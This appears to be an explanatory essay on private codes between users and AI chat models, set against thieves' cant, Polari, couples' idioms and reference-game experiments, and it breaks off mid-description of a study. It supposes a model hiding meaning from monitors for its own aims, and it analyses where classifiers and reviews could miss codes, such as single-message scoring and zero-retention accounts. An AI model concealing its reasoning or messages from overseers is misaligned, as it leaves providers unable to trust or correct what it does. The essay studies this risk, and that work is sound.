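# Private codes invented by users and AI models, and whether overseers can read them

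## What a private code between a user and a model is

A private code is a set of words, phrases or symbols whose meaning two or more parties have agreed on, and which an outsider would take to mean something else. Families, couples, prisoners and longtime coworkers use them. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with AI chat models, some of them every day, which raises the questions of whether a person and a model can build such a code too, and whether anyone reading their conversations would notice.

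A user and a model can develop a private code without either setting out to hide anything. In a harmless example, a user complains to a chat model every week about a Monday status meeting. One evening the user writes that the meeting was like having teeth pulled, the model asks whether there was any anaesthetic, and from then on both call the meeting "the dentist". Some weeks later the user types "dentist moved to Thursday, help me get out of it" and the model replies with a polite email to a manager. A stranger who saw only the user's message would think it was about a dental appointment.

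"The dentist" is a co-invented code, a private code that a user and a model developed together in conversation, whether or not either meant to hide anything. It doesn't much matter who came up with the word, as long as the other adopted it.

How private the code is depends on how much of the conversation outsiders have seen. Suppose twenty strangers read only the message about Thursday, and fifteen take it to be about a dental appointment. The code's opacity, which is the outsiders' error rate, is then 75%. If twenty other strangers read the whole conversation, including the joke about pulling teeth, perhaps one gets it wrong, and the opacity is 5%. An opacity figure therefore means little without a description of what the outsiders saw. It also doesn't measure intent, since a nickname that grew out of a joke can be more opaque than a clumsy attempt at secrecy.

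### How the model keeps up its side

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far:

$$P(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

That calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers that training fixed before the user arrived, and the text on the right of the bar. This text has to fit into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that all the information Claude has comes either from training or from the current context, and that every turn of a chat sends the whole window through the model again.

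The model therefore rereads the joke about teeth each time, rather than remembering it as the user does. "The dentist" works because the exchange that gave the word its meaning is still in the context window, which makes the meeting a much more likely reading than a dental surgery.

A very long chat can fill even today's large context windows. Current flagship Claude models can take in up to a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When the window is full, some chat services drop the oldest turns first, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Others replace the original text with a summary written by the model, a step known as compaction, which may lose details. Either method could make a nickname unusable. The summary might replace "the dentist" with "the Monday meeting", which ends the code, or it might keep "the dentist" but lose the explanation,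 which leaves the model about as able to understand it as a stranger.

### Where the code is when the session ends

A code lasts longest in the user's memory, where closing a chat doesn't erase it. The user can start a new conversation, with the same model or another company's, and restore the code with a single sentence.

The current conversation is more fragile, because a new chat starts without the exchange about teeth. The user can usually reopen the old transcript, and on paid plans Claude can search earlier chats on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

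Saved memory consists of notes from earlier conversations that the chat service gives the model in later ones, usually before the user's first message. When OpenAI added the feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved a note when the user gave it a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that from April 2025 a background process drew on past chats to write memories without any request, and that in 2026 the company rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. Claude saves notes by topic during the chat. On both services, a nickname can therefore carry over into later conversations even if nobody asked for it to be saved.

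A given nickname may not be saved to memory. ChatGPT's memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and by default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, for which people might especially want a private word. On both services, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. A note could then read "the user's dentist is now on Thursdays" when the chat that explained the private meaning of "dentist" is gone. Someone who reviewed only the note would have less information about what it meant than a reader of the original chat.

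Neither holding a session nor ending it changes the model's weights. A code can enter the weights only if the provider (the company that runs the model and holds the record of its conversations) later trains a model on those conversations. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on data from business accounts. A later model would probably not learn one person's name for one meeting, because that name would be such a small part of the training data. It would be more likely to learn a phrase that thousands of users share. But a code in the weights is no longer private to one user and one model, since everyone who uses the new model uses the same weights.

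### Who reads the conversations, and when

Clark (1996), in *Using language*, separates the participants in a conversation from overhearers, who hear it but take no part. A bystander is an overhearer who is openly present, an eavesdropper listens without the speaker's awareness, and there are several varieties in between. A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads conversations to find harmful use or harmful model behaviour, seems to be one of these, because providers disclose that they monitor but nothing in the chat reminds the user of it. Clark also observes that an addressee can count on the speaker having designed the words for her to understand, while an overhearer has to work out the meaning by other means.

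Most of the monitoring is automatic and happens during the chat. Anthropic uses a set of classifiers, which are Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that several can run on the same conversation at once. When one flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the reply, or in rare cases stop it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares one such classifier, which Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, to an email spam filter. In tests on synthetic conversations, it caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic has since run it on a portion of real Claude traffic. The test results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the classifier would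 work if a user and a model had renamed the things they were discussing.

How well a monitor can read a private code depends a great deal on how much text it is given. A classifier that scores single messages is like the first twenty strangers, while one that scores whole conversations is closer to the second twenty. Developers have been moving towards the wider view for reasons unrelated to nicknames. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Claude, proposes an "exchange classifier" that judges each stretch of the model's output together with the conversation around it, so it can identify harmful outputs that would look harmless alone.

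Even a whole conversation may not give enough context to interpret a request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers cases where a user shows signs of distress or harmful intent in one chat and makes an ordinary-looking request in another. To connect the two, a specially trained model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about the earlier chat. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. In its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how often the model still misses the connection.

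Other monitoring happens after the fact. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics to see what people use Claude for. To look for some kinds of misuse, such as harmful cyber activity, it also has a model summarise individual interactions and then looks for patterns in the summaries across an account. People review some cases and investigate the most severe ones. A summary can help or mislead a reviewer, depending on how much of the conversation the summariser has read. A summariser that has read the joke about teeth will probably write "work meeting", so the reviewer doesn't have to work out the code, but one that has read only a late fragment may well record the topic as dental care.

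Filters on training data come later still. Before a provider trains a new model on a collection of text, it can run programs to remove what it doesn't want the model to learn. Unlike monitoring, this filtering doesn't lead to warnings or account closures. Whatever the filter misses can end up in the new model's weights.

### Habit, concealment by the user, concealment by the model

"The dentist" grew from habit. Its opacity is a side effect of two parties talking often and shortening what they say. Clark would expect this, since the common ground between two people (what they believe they share) grows with the time they spend together. If a monitor misreads such a code, the harm is likely to be small, such as a false alarm or a misclassified conversation.

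A user may also want a code for concealment. In Clark's example, a man asks a friend whether she has seen "you-know-what" come by, so that someone within earshot won't learn what he has lost. The user may want to hide something from someone other than the provider. An employee who uses a company account to look for a new job might ask the model to call the search "the garden", because the owners of such accounts can export their members' conversations. With Claude, this includes "incognito" chats, which don't appear in the member's own history. The reasons for concealment may be innocent, shameful or criminal, and the code word alone doesn't show which. Psychologists have long studied codes that form through habit separately from those meant to conceal. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite one experiment on what overhearers understand of ordinary talk between partners, and another on partners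 who try to hide what they are referring to.

The model might also help to conceal meaning for reasons of its own, favouring wording that the user can follow but a monitor cannot, in pursuit of an aim the provider did not give it. The user might be a willing partner or might have no idea. This worries AI safety researchers more than nicknames do, because it would make the record of what a model says a poor guide to what it is doing. It is also a much stronger claim about the model than anything in the dentist story, where the model only had to keep using a word already in its context window. Steganography, which hides the existence of a message inside an innocent-looking one, is closely related.

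A phrase used out of habit can later become a way to hide meaning. This happens to "the dentist" if the user's manager starts to read the chats, even though the wording stays the same. A transcript may show when the phrase first appeared but not when its purpose changed.

### The provider usually holds the record

The main difference between human slang and a code invented by a user and a model is that the code's invention is usually on record. People use slang mostly in speech, and Clark includes among the basic features of face-to-face conversation that words fade quickly and leave no record. A prison guard who overhears an odd word cannot go back to the conversation in which two inmates agreed on it. A chat model's provider can usually look back at how a word was coined, because it holds both sides of the conversation in order. That record often includes the turn in which the word got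 its meaning, which may be enough to reveal the code.

In a fair number of cases, the provider has no full record of how a code was formed. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Yet eligible business customers can use the Fable models with no retention for a limited time, and Anthropic is introducing an arrangement under which customers may keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Real-time classifiers still run in both cases, but these customers avoid Anthropic's later review, the part of monitoring that would help most with a code that took months to form. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no outside provider. Even a complete record of the chats leaves out what the user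 never typed. If two friends agree over dinner that "the dentist" means something else, and one of them then uses the word with a model, the provider's record won't include their agreement.

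## Thieves' cant, prison slang and Polari

Before people began typing to chat models, outsiders usually had no transcripts of a private code and had to learn its words from somebody who used them. English writers were collecting words this way by the 1560s, and linguists and sociologists have done so since. Their records provide a fair amount of evidence about how such vocabularies work and what happens when outsiders learn them.

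In 1770 four women stood trial at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, for robbing a widow of her cloak. When a constable questioned them, one had growled at another, "Don't you turn pastry-cook". A note in the trial record explains that this meant not to inform on the rest. Bailey (2025) points out in *The Language of Crime, or I Cant Understand You* that the court's records contain many such notes, because witnesses kept using or reporting cant. Cant (or argot) is the special vocabulary of a group that wants to be hard for outsiders to understand.

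The linguist Michael Halliday thought that some of these vocabularies were more than sets of secret words. In *Anti-Languages* (1976), he defined an anti-society as a society set up inside another as a conscious alternative to it, and an anti-language as the language it produces. His three cases were the speech of Elizabethan vagabonds, who lived by begging and theft and whose speech was partly recorded by pamphleteers of the time; the language of the Calcutta underworld, which Bhaktiprasad Mallik documented in a 1972 book; and *grypserka*, a variety of Polish spoken by inmates of prisons and reform schools, which Adam Podgórecki described in 1973. The name *grypserka* comes from a slang word for a smuggled letter. Halliday admitted that most of the evidence was at the level of travellers' tales. Much of it came as word lists, which give a word's meaning but rarely show how people used it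 in conversation.

### Old grammar, new words

The simplest kind of anti-language replaces old words with new ones and keeps the grammar, a process Halliday called relexicalisation. Thomas Harman's *A Caveat for comen Cursetors* (1567), a pamphlet about vagabonds by a gentleman from Kent, ends with a sample conversation in which one rogue tells another, "I couched a hogshead in a skipper this darkmans". Harman translates this as saying that he lay down to sleep in a barn that night. The pronoun, articles, preposition and past tense are all plain English, so someone who knows no cant can still tell that the speaker did something, somewhere, at some time.

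New terms followed the same pattern a century later. In *Canting terms in early English prose*, Gotti examined 37 cant terms, or new senses of old ones, that the writer Richard Head was the first to record in print, in the 1660s. He counted 31 nouns, four adjectives, two verbs and no grammatical words.

These codes also replace only some words. New words are most common for the parts of the group's life that differ most from everyone else's, such as crimes, tools, victims, police and punishments. Elizabethan thieves who stole packages had a "lift" to take the package, a "marker" to receive it and a "santer" who waited outside to carry it off. To "cly the jerk" meant to be whipped. In Calcutta, Mallik recorded a word for swallowing a stolen object to avoid detection and another for secretly sharing bread with a convict. Standard Bengali had no set word for either idea, though people could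 explain them in it.

Halliday also noticed that the vocabulary was far larger than the work required. Mallik had listed 21 words for "bomb", 24 for "girl" and 41 for "police". A few of these marked technical distinctions, but most were synonyms by ordinary standards. Halliday called this overlexicalisation. Students of slang would attribute it to a constant search for originality, for humour or sometimes secrecy. Halliday thought that speakers were also competing and showing off, and that words for the same thing carried different attitudes towards it.

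### How far secrecy explains them

Mallik asked 400 "criminals and anti-social elements" why they used the language, and 385 replied. Secrecy was the most common answer, with 158 replies (41%), while 132 (34%) mentioned the language's force or artistry, and 26 did not know.

Halliday accepted that secrecy was part of the explanation for anti-languages, since thieves sometimes have to communicate in front of a victim, and prisoners in front of a jailer. He called secrecy a "necessary strategic property" of anti-languages, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they exist.

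Halliday's best evidence came from Polish prisons. The inmates divided themselves into "people" and "suckers", with further grades inside each, and a man's place depended partly on how he spoke. He could be demoted to sucker for selling grypserka, the inmates' language, to the police, for breaking the rules of verbal contests, or for refusing to learn the language. Secrecy could explain the first penalty but not the last, since a man who never learns a code can't give it away. Podgórecki's explanation was that prisoners under heavy pressure needed solidarity and a way to hold on to a sense of self. Halliday concluded that grypserka served to create and maintain the inmates' alternative social order, and that the language was secret because the order itself was secret.

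The argument is plausible, though it leans heavily on one prison study. Halliday also distinguished people's reasons for using an anti-language from its origins, and hardly anyone has recorded the origins. (Harman did hear a story that one person invented cant about thirty years earlier and was later hanged.) The claim is therefore hard to test, and Mallik's survey is weak evidence either way.

Later scholars have taken up the idea with reservations. *Revisiting antilanguage* (Hornoiu, 2022) cites Connie Eble's study of American college slang. That slang also had many synonyms and some hostility to authority, but Eble found it only mildly and occasionally adversarial, and its words did not cluster around the things that set students apart from other people. Having a lot of slang is therefore weak evidence that a group has anything to hide.

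In some cases secrecy seems to have been the only purpose. According to evidence at a 1757 trial, Catherine Walker stood next to Elizabeth Riley and hissed "Gammon", a signal for her accomplices to walk in front of Riley and slow her down while Walker took Riley's watch. An essay on secret languages in The Junket describes the siege of Tangier in 1680, when Irish soldiers defending the British-held city spoke Irish on the walls because the besieging army included English-born renegades.

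Both stories fit Halliday's view better than they first seem to. Walker needed only one word, and the soldiers didn't need to invent any because they already had a language that the eavesdroppers didn't know. A brief need for secrecy does not seem to lead people to invent many words for the same thing, such as 41 for the police.

Gay men were the main speakers of Polari, which was most common in Britain from the 1930s to the 1970s, but theatre people, merchant seamen and some lesbians and prostitutes also used it, according to Lancaster University's *Polari*. Its words came from Italian, Yiddish, rhyming slang, older cant and several other sources. "Bona" meant good, "vada" look, "omi" man and "eek" face. Sex between men was a crime for most of this period. Paul Baker, the linguist who interviewed some of the last speakers in the 1990s, told Zaltzman (2019), in *Polari*, that a man could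 be arrested for smiling and winking at a passing stranger who turned out to be an undercover policeman.

Concealment was clearly important in Polari. A man who suspected that a new acquaintance was gay could use a Polari word in conversation. If the other man answered with one, it was safe to go on, and if he didn't, he had probably noticed nothing. Friends could also use Polari to talk about the people around them on a bus or in a shop without being understood. This sometimes failed. One speaker told Baker about discussing a handsome shop assistant in Polari with a friend in Italy, and hearing the assistant say thank you. The whole shop had understood because so much of the vocabulary was close to Italian.

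Still, secrecy doesn't explain a good deal of Polari. Speakers called the police "Lily Law", "Betty Bracelets" or "Hilda Handcuffs", though one discreet word would have hidden the subject just as well. According to Baker, the feminine names made policemen less frightening. Older men sometimes taught newcomers the vocabulary, along with a camp attitude of making light of danger. People also used Polari to insult each other.

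Perhaps danger gave gay men a reason to keep Polari going, while company and humour shaped how it sounded. Halliday's claim still holds in a weaker form. Secrecy was one of the main reasons for Polari, possibly the largest, but it can't explain most of the details.

### How outsiders got the words

Harman got his from beggars who came to his house in Kent. He had kept the house for twenty years, and began questioning them when illness confined him there. By his account, not one in twenty would reveal anything until he tried flattery, money and food. He also had to promise never to disclose their names or anything they showed him. The beggars told him that the "upright men", who ranked near the top among vagabonds, would beat them badly and perhaps kill them if they found out.

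He then printed more than a hundred of their words with translations, the specimen conversation, and a long list of vagabonds' names. He hoped this would make justices and constables more vigilant.

Later collectors worked in much the same way. Head, who advertised a dictionary of "old words" and those "now most in use" on the title page of *The canting academy* (1673), wrote that his greatest help came from prisoners in Newgate, who would not say a word until he had given them plenty to drink. Hunter Living Histories' *James Hardy Vaux* (2008) reproduces a word list by a convict in Australia, who wrote down his fellow convicts' "flash" language for magistrates to use. The rule against selling grypserka to the police suggests that some Polish inmates did sell it.

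Informers were not always right, or at least not always believed. At a counterfeiting trial in 1789, a policeman told the court that coiners called crowns "bulls" and shillings "bobs". The defence lawyer said he doubted that the policeman knew cant well, because those meanings would make the sums in the account books in evidence wrong. An overhearer with a list of equivalents can guess what a word means, but still has to check the guess against the rest of the evidence.

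Polari reached the public through the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne*, which from 1965 to 1968 featured Julian and Sandy, two camp characters who greeted the host with lines such as "How bona to vada your eek". The scriptwriters, Barry Took and Marty Feldman, took the idea from the two actors' private conversation, and one of the actors, Kenneth Williams, supplied words and meanings. In *The Construction of gay identity via Polari*, Baker found 53 different Polari words in 51 of the sketches, used 815 times in about 33,000 words of script, or roughly 2.5%. The characters sometimes explained the words, as when Julian offered "jugged riah" and added that this was Polari for hair.

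In nearly all these cases, an insider revealed the code for money, drink, favour or laughs. The exception is the Italian shop assistant, who happened to speak one of the languages the code was made from. When thousands of people share a vocabulary, any of them can reveal it to outsiders.

### Replacement and decline

Harman expected his word list to go out of date, because the vagabonds had already begun to devise new terms for certain things and would, he wrote, alter the rest in time. Head reported a century later that the words were still changing. His informants told him that rogues had to keep replacing the most revealing ones, "least growing too common their own words should betray them".

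The printed lists can't show how fast the words changed. Gotti counted 187 entries in the dictionary that Head published in 1665, and fewer than one in five were new or had a new meaning. Either most of the old words had survived a hundred years of exposure, or Head was copying words that nobody used any more. Copying was common. The preface to Awdeley and Harman (1907), *The Rogues and Vagabonds of Shakespeare's Youth*, identifies one later pamphlet that reprinted Harman outright and others that borrowed from him, including works by the playwright Thomas Dekker. Writers who sold cant dictionaries also had an interest in telling the public that earlier ones were useless. Some replacement still seems likely, because Harman and Head both describe it and cant speakers had an obvious motive.

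Other words stopped being secret. Head added "kidnapper", and within about twenty years John Bunyan was using it in *The Pilgrim's Progress*. "Fence", for someone who sells stolen goods, also became widely known.

Polari's vocabulary survived, but fewer people spoke it. Baker estimates that nine million people listened each week to *Round the Horne*, whose characters Julian and Sandy spoke Polari, while Zaltzman puts the audience at up to 15 million. The novelist Philip Hensher, reviewing a book of Baker's in *The Spectator*, blames the programme for much of the decline. He argues that after Julian and Sandy, a stranger on a bus could fail to understand a remark in Polari but still be certain that a gay man had made it.

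The broadcasts made Polari recognisable to millions of listeners, which for a speaker in danger of arrest was worse than having its meanings understood. Many of those meanings stayed hidden. The scripts used about an eighth of the vocabulary that Baker collected and left out many of its sexual terms. Some of the words they did use had a second meaning that most listeners missed, as did the writers. Took told Baker that he had not known that "dish" could mean the anus or that "plate" could refer to oral sex, though Williams and his fellow actor may well have known.

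Radio's role in killing Polari is less clear than Hensher suggests. Some of Baker's interviewees said that Polari already seemed old-fashioned by the late 1960s. Baker also cites the writer Hugh David, who thought it was almost extinct by then and credited the sketches with reviving it. In 1967 a new law partly decriminalised sex between men, which reduced the need for secrecy. The gay liberation movement of the 1970s wanted openness and disliked camp, and younger men didn't want to talk like their elders. The order of events suggests that exposure mattered less than whether speakers wanted to replace the words that outsiders had learned. Thieves in the 1670s still risked hanging and kept coining words, whereas gay men after 1967 had less to fear and few wanted a new Polari.

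Some older gay men and theatre people still use a little Polari, according to Lancaster University's *What's Polari?*. Darwin College reports a recent burst of public interest after the singer Olly Alexander named an album after it.

### One person and one model

A co-invented code would almost certainly keep ordinary grammar, as all these vocabularies did. "Dentist moved to Thursday" is plain English with one noun changed, and a model can understand it if the explanation is in its context window. Someone who overhears "darkmans" or "vada" notices a strange word even without understanding it. Piechota (2019), in *A Socio-Cultural Aspect of Anti-language*, cites the historian Bronisław Geremek's observation that people treat the mere choice of a secret code as suspicious. "Dentist" is an ordinary word, like "pastry-cook" or "bull", so it gives an overhearer no such cue.

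The private words would probably also relate to whatever the user is most worried about, but 41 words for the same thing are less likely. Overlexicalisation develops over years as many speakers try to outdo each other, and two parties rarely need more than a word or two for the same thing. A monitor that looked for large numbers of synonyms might work well on a criminal forum but find nothing in a single chat.

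Speakers replace an exposed code word only if they find out it has been exposed. Thieves could see that their words had appeared in print or come up in court. A user might find out from a warning or a closed account, and could then change the word. If the provider reads the conversation but does nothing visible, the user has no reason to change it. Providers therefore face a problem police have long had, because acting on a code they understand may reveal that they understand it.

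The social side of cant mostly has no counterpart in a code between a user and a model. The user has no rank to lose by speaking it badly, and there are no other speakers to recognise in a crowd. If Halliday is right that anti-languages grow mainly out of an alternative society, a user and a model should end up with a handful of private words and nothing like grypserka. The best Polari speakers may be a closer comparison. They altered words on the spot until even others who knew Polari could not follow, and two friends can do that without a community.

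Older men taught Polari to newcomers one at a time, and each newcomer was another person who might reveal it. When a user and a model share a code, nobody else has to learn it. The model can learn a word from one sentence of explanation, although that sentence often stays in the provider's record.

The user and the model also don't share any danger. Harman's informants risked a beating, and a Polish inmate who talked to the police lost his standing among the people he had to live with. The user may have a job, an account or their liberty at stake, but the model faces no comparable punishment. Unless the model is hiding something for reasons of its own, a reviewer with access to the conversation can ask it what "the dentist" means.

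## Private shorthand between two people, and what outsiders understand of it

Couples invent private words too, though they usually aren't hiding them from any authorities. Skeptophilia (2021), a personal blog, describes a couple who always laugh when they hear Bill Withers's "Ain't No Sunshine", though it isn't a funny song. Years earlier, they had stayed at a bed and breakfast in Spain, where the man in the next room practised it on the trombone for what seemed like hours. A stranger who knew the song by heart couldn't work out why they were laughing.

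Communication researchers call a word, phrase or gesture of this kind a personal idiom. *Couples' personal idioms* (Hopper, Knapp and Scott, 1981) is an early study of them. In *Did You Bring the Yarmulke for the Cabbage Patch Kid?*, Bell, Buerkel-Rothfuss and Gore (1987) asked 100 heterosexual couples about idioms they had created. The couples reported 647, an average of about 6.5 per couple.

The most common idioms are nicknames such as "Honeybear" or "Pookie", according to Macmillan's *Characteristics of Verbal Communication*, a textbook chapter. These are only weakly private, since anyone who hears one can tell it is a pet name. The question in the title of Bell's paper is harder to understand. Its grammar is ordinary, but a stranger could only guess what one partner was supposed to have brought.

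Bell and colleagues sorted the idioms into eight functions: nicknames, expressions of affection, requests, confrontations, teasing insults, labels for outsiders, sexual invitations, and sexual references or euphemisms. Couples mostly used the insults and the labels for outsiders when other people were present, much as friends used Polari to discuss strangers on a bus. They usually kept the sexual idioms for when they were alone, so the main purpose of those idioms can't have been to hide their meaning from overhearers.

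For both men and women, greater love, commitment and closeness were associated with more idioms that expressed affection, invited sex or referred to it. Happily married couples also report more idioms than unhappily married ones, according to Macmillan. It isn't clear why. Closeness may produce idioms, idioms may make people feel closer, or close couples may remember more of them when a researcher asks.

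Close partners also tend to overestimate how well they understand each other. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had people follow directions from either a friend or a stranger. Those directed by a friend were more likely to reach for an object that the friend could not see and so could not have meant. In two more experiments in the same paper, people overestimated how well they had conveyed the meaning of ambiguous phrases, and did so more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger.

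People who know what a phrase means are poor judges of how outsiders will understand it. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on miscommunication, describes a 1995 experiment by Keysar and Bly with the forgotten idiom "the goose hangs high". One group learned that it meant the future looks good, and another that the future looks gloomy. Each group thought an uninformed listener would probably guess the meaning it had been taught. A couple's opinion is therefore weak evidence of how private their language is, and researchers have to test outsiders to measure it.

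### How a description turns into a name

Couples' idioms are hard to use for such a test because hardly anyone recorded the conversations in which they began. Psychologists instead have two people build a small vocabulary in the laboratory, using a repeated reference game. One player describes odd shapes so that the other can pick them out, and they go through the same shapes several times. In a 1964 study by Krauss and Weinheimer, a shape first called "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" was eventually called "martini".

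The best-known version comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 tangram figures, which are silhouettes made from seven simple pieces. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the second set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times with the same figures in new orders, which took about 25 minutes.

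In the first round, one director described a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. In the second, the description was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", said as if to check. The third was nearly the same but without the questioning tone. From the fourth round to the end, the figure was "the ice skater".

The descriptions of most of the other figures also got shorter. Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure in the first round, and eight words and about one turn in the last. Players got only 2% of the placements wrong, so the shorter descriptions didn't reduce their accuracy much.

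Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shrinkage by a process in which the director proposes a description and the matcher either accepts it or shows that it isn't good enough. One director called a figure "the rabbit" and got only a doubtful "uh" in reply. The director added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. After that, "the rabbit" was a convention, a way of referring to something that both parties keep using because each expects the other to use it. The share of placements that needed only a description from the director and an acceptance from the matcher rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

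Descriptions get shorter within a round because fewer figures are left to confuse, but this doesn't fully explain why they shorten. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each figure they placed. If the number of figures left were the only cause, the decline should have been the same in the sixth round, but it was only 0.4 words per figure. By then the pairs had names that worked however many figures were left.

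In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) repeated the experiment online with many more people. The 83 pairs in their main sample typed to each other in a chat box. In the first round, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4% did in the last round. Someone who read only the end of such a chat would therefore see the names in use but almost no discussion of what they meant.

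Directors tended to drop whole phrases at once, and they kept nouns far more often than words like "the" or "and". Words that a director had used for only one shape in the first round were also more likely to last than words used for several. In the final descriptions, 57% of the words had appeared in the first description of the same shape, so an outsider who has the beginning of the conversation can often find the eventual name there, along with an explanation. The other 43% included synonyms of earlier words, such as "leg" for "foot", and new words, such as "portrait", which one pair only began to call a shape in the third round.

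Different pairs settled on different names for the same shape, even when their first descriptions were similar. Learning one pair's vocabulary is therefore of limited help in understanding another's.

### A separate dictionary for each partner

After six rounds of one such game, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with someone new. The speakers went back to long descriptions rather than reuse their short names, then worked out shorter descriptions with the new partner. They seemed to keep track of which names they had established with which listener.

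Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose a mathematical account of how people do this. In their model, a person does not carry around one fixed dictionary. For each partner, the person estimates what words mean to that partner, starting from what most people mean by them and revising the estimate as the two of them talk:

$$P(\phi_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid \phi_k)\; P(\phi_k \mid \Theta)\; P(\Theta)$$

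Here $\phi_k$ is partner $k$'s dictionary, $\Theta$ is the general pattern of meanings in the community, and $D_k$ is the history of exchanges with that partner. The first term on the right is how likely those exchanges would be if the partner used a given dictionary. The last two terms are the prior, which is what someone would expect of the partner's dictionary before the two have talked. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

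"The dentist" can serve as an example, this time between two coworkers, with invented numbers. Suppose that Ben thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana uses "the dentist" as a name for the Monday meeting, and a 99% chance that she uses it only in the ordinary sense. If she has the private meaning, she will call the meeting "the dentist" half the time. If she doesn't, she might still do so as a passing joke, say one time in a hundred. Then she says it, and it's obvious that she is talking about the meeting. Ben's new estimate that "the dentist" is her name for the meeting is

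$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

The second time she does it, the same calculation starts from 34% and gives a 96% probability of the private meaning. A third time raises it to 99.9%, although Ben began nearly certain of the ordinary meaning.

When Ben meets a new coworker, his estimate returns to about 1%, because one person's odd habit is weak evidence about everybody else. But if several coworkers turn out to use the word this way, it is office slang rather than a private code. Ben's estimate of the general pattern $\Theta$ then shifts too, and he begins to expect the usage from strangers in the same office.

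In a small vocabulary, hearing one word used also gives evidence about what the others mean. In the simplest case that Hawkins and colleagues simulate, there are two objects, a circle and a square, and two new words, here called "fep" and "dax". Each word could mean either object, which gives four possible dictionaries, all equally likely at first. Suppose a partner says "fep" about the circle. The partner was certain to say this if "fep" means circle and "dax" means square, and would never have said it if the meanings were reversed. If both words mean circle, or both mean square, neither word was a better choice, so the chance of hearing "fep" was 50%. The four dictionaries therefore have weights of 1, 0, ½ and ½, which scale to probabilities of 50%, 0%, 25% and 25%.

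The listener is now 75% sure that "fep" means circle and 75% sure that "dax" means square, although nobody has said "dax" yet. An outsider who works out one word of a code may learn something about the others in the same way.

The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. Suppose a speaker has two words for an object and thinks each has a 45% chance of pointing the listener to the wrong thing. If the speaker uses both, the chance that both mislead the listener is only about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). Otherwise the words either both work or contradict each other, and a contradiction leaves the listener no worse off, so the second word is worth the extra effort. After a few successes the speaker is fairly sure of both words and can drop one. In the simulations, the average message fell from about one and a half words to one.

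People don't do these sums on paper, and real words are vaguer than "fep". But the model is useful for predicting what overhearers will understand, because the formula doesn't require the person estimating to be part of the conversation. An overhearer who sees only "dentist moved to Thursday" has no reason to change their estimate from 1%, but one who has read the three earlier exchanges could do the same calculation as Ben and reach 99.9%. If understanding depended only on this calculation, an outsider with a full transcript would understand a private code as well as the people who made it.

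### What overhearers recover

Overhearers don't understand a conversation quite as well as the people in it, even when they hear all of it. Schober and Clark tested this in 1989, in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*. Some overhearers listened to a whole reference game, while others started listening in the third round. Those who heard everything did better than the latecomers, but the players did better than both groups. Still, overhearers in this and later experiments scored far above chance.

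*It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) summarises Schober and Clark's explanation that the people in a conversation build up understanding together, while an overhearer only receives the result. When the matcher says "uh", the director explains that the rabbit is asleep, but nobody clarifies anything for a confused overhearer. The conversation moves on as soon as the matcher is satisfied, which may be before an overhearer has understood.

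Those players had no reason to hide anything. In *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987), Clark and Schaefer asked pairs of friends to hide what they were talking about from an overhearer. The friends could use things they knew about each other that the overhearer didn't, yet overhearers could often still work out what they meant.

Fleming and Darley (1991), in *Mixed Messages*, found almost the opposite. They asked teenagers to videotape themselves giving the location of a secret meeting or saying which of two objects they preferred. In some tapes the teenagers told the truth, and in others they misled everyone. In the rest, they had to tell a chosen audience the truth while giving other viewers a believable false answer. The audiences were the other teenagers who made tapes, their friends, their parents and adult strangers. The teenagers used hand signals and teenage slang to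 send hidden messages, which the intended audiences understood and the others didn't notice.

The difference probably comes largely from what the outsiders thought they were doing. Clark and Schaefer's overhearers were trying to identify particular things, so they knew there was something to work out. In Fleming and Darley's experiment, the unintended audiences already had an answer that made sense. The second situation is more worrying for a monitor, because a reader who is satisfied with the innocent meaning has no reason to reread the conversation.

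*Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, is the most thorough measurement of how opaque reference games are to outsiders. The researchers took transcripts from a large collection of online games in which groups of two to six people described the same 12 shapes over six rounds. People who had not played then read transcripts, each covering one description of one shape and any replies, and chose which of the 12 shapes the players meant.

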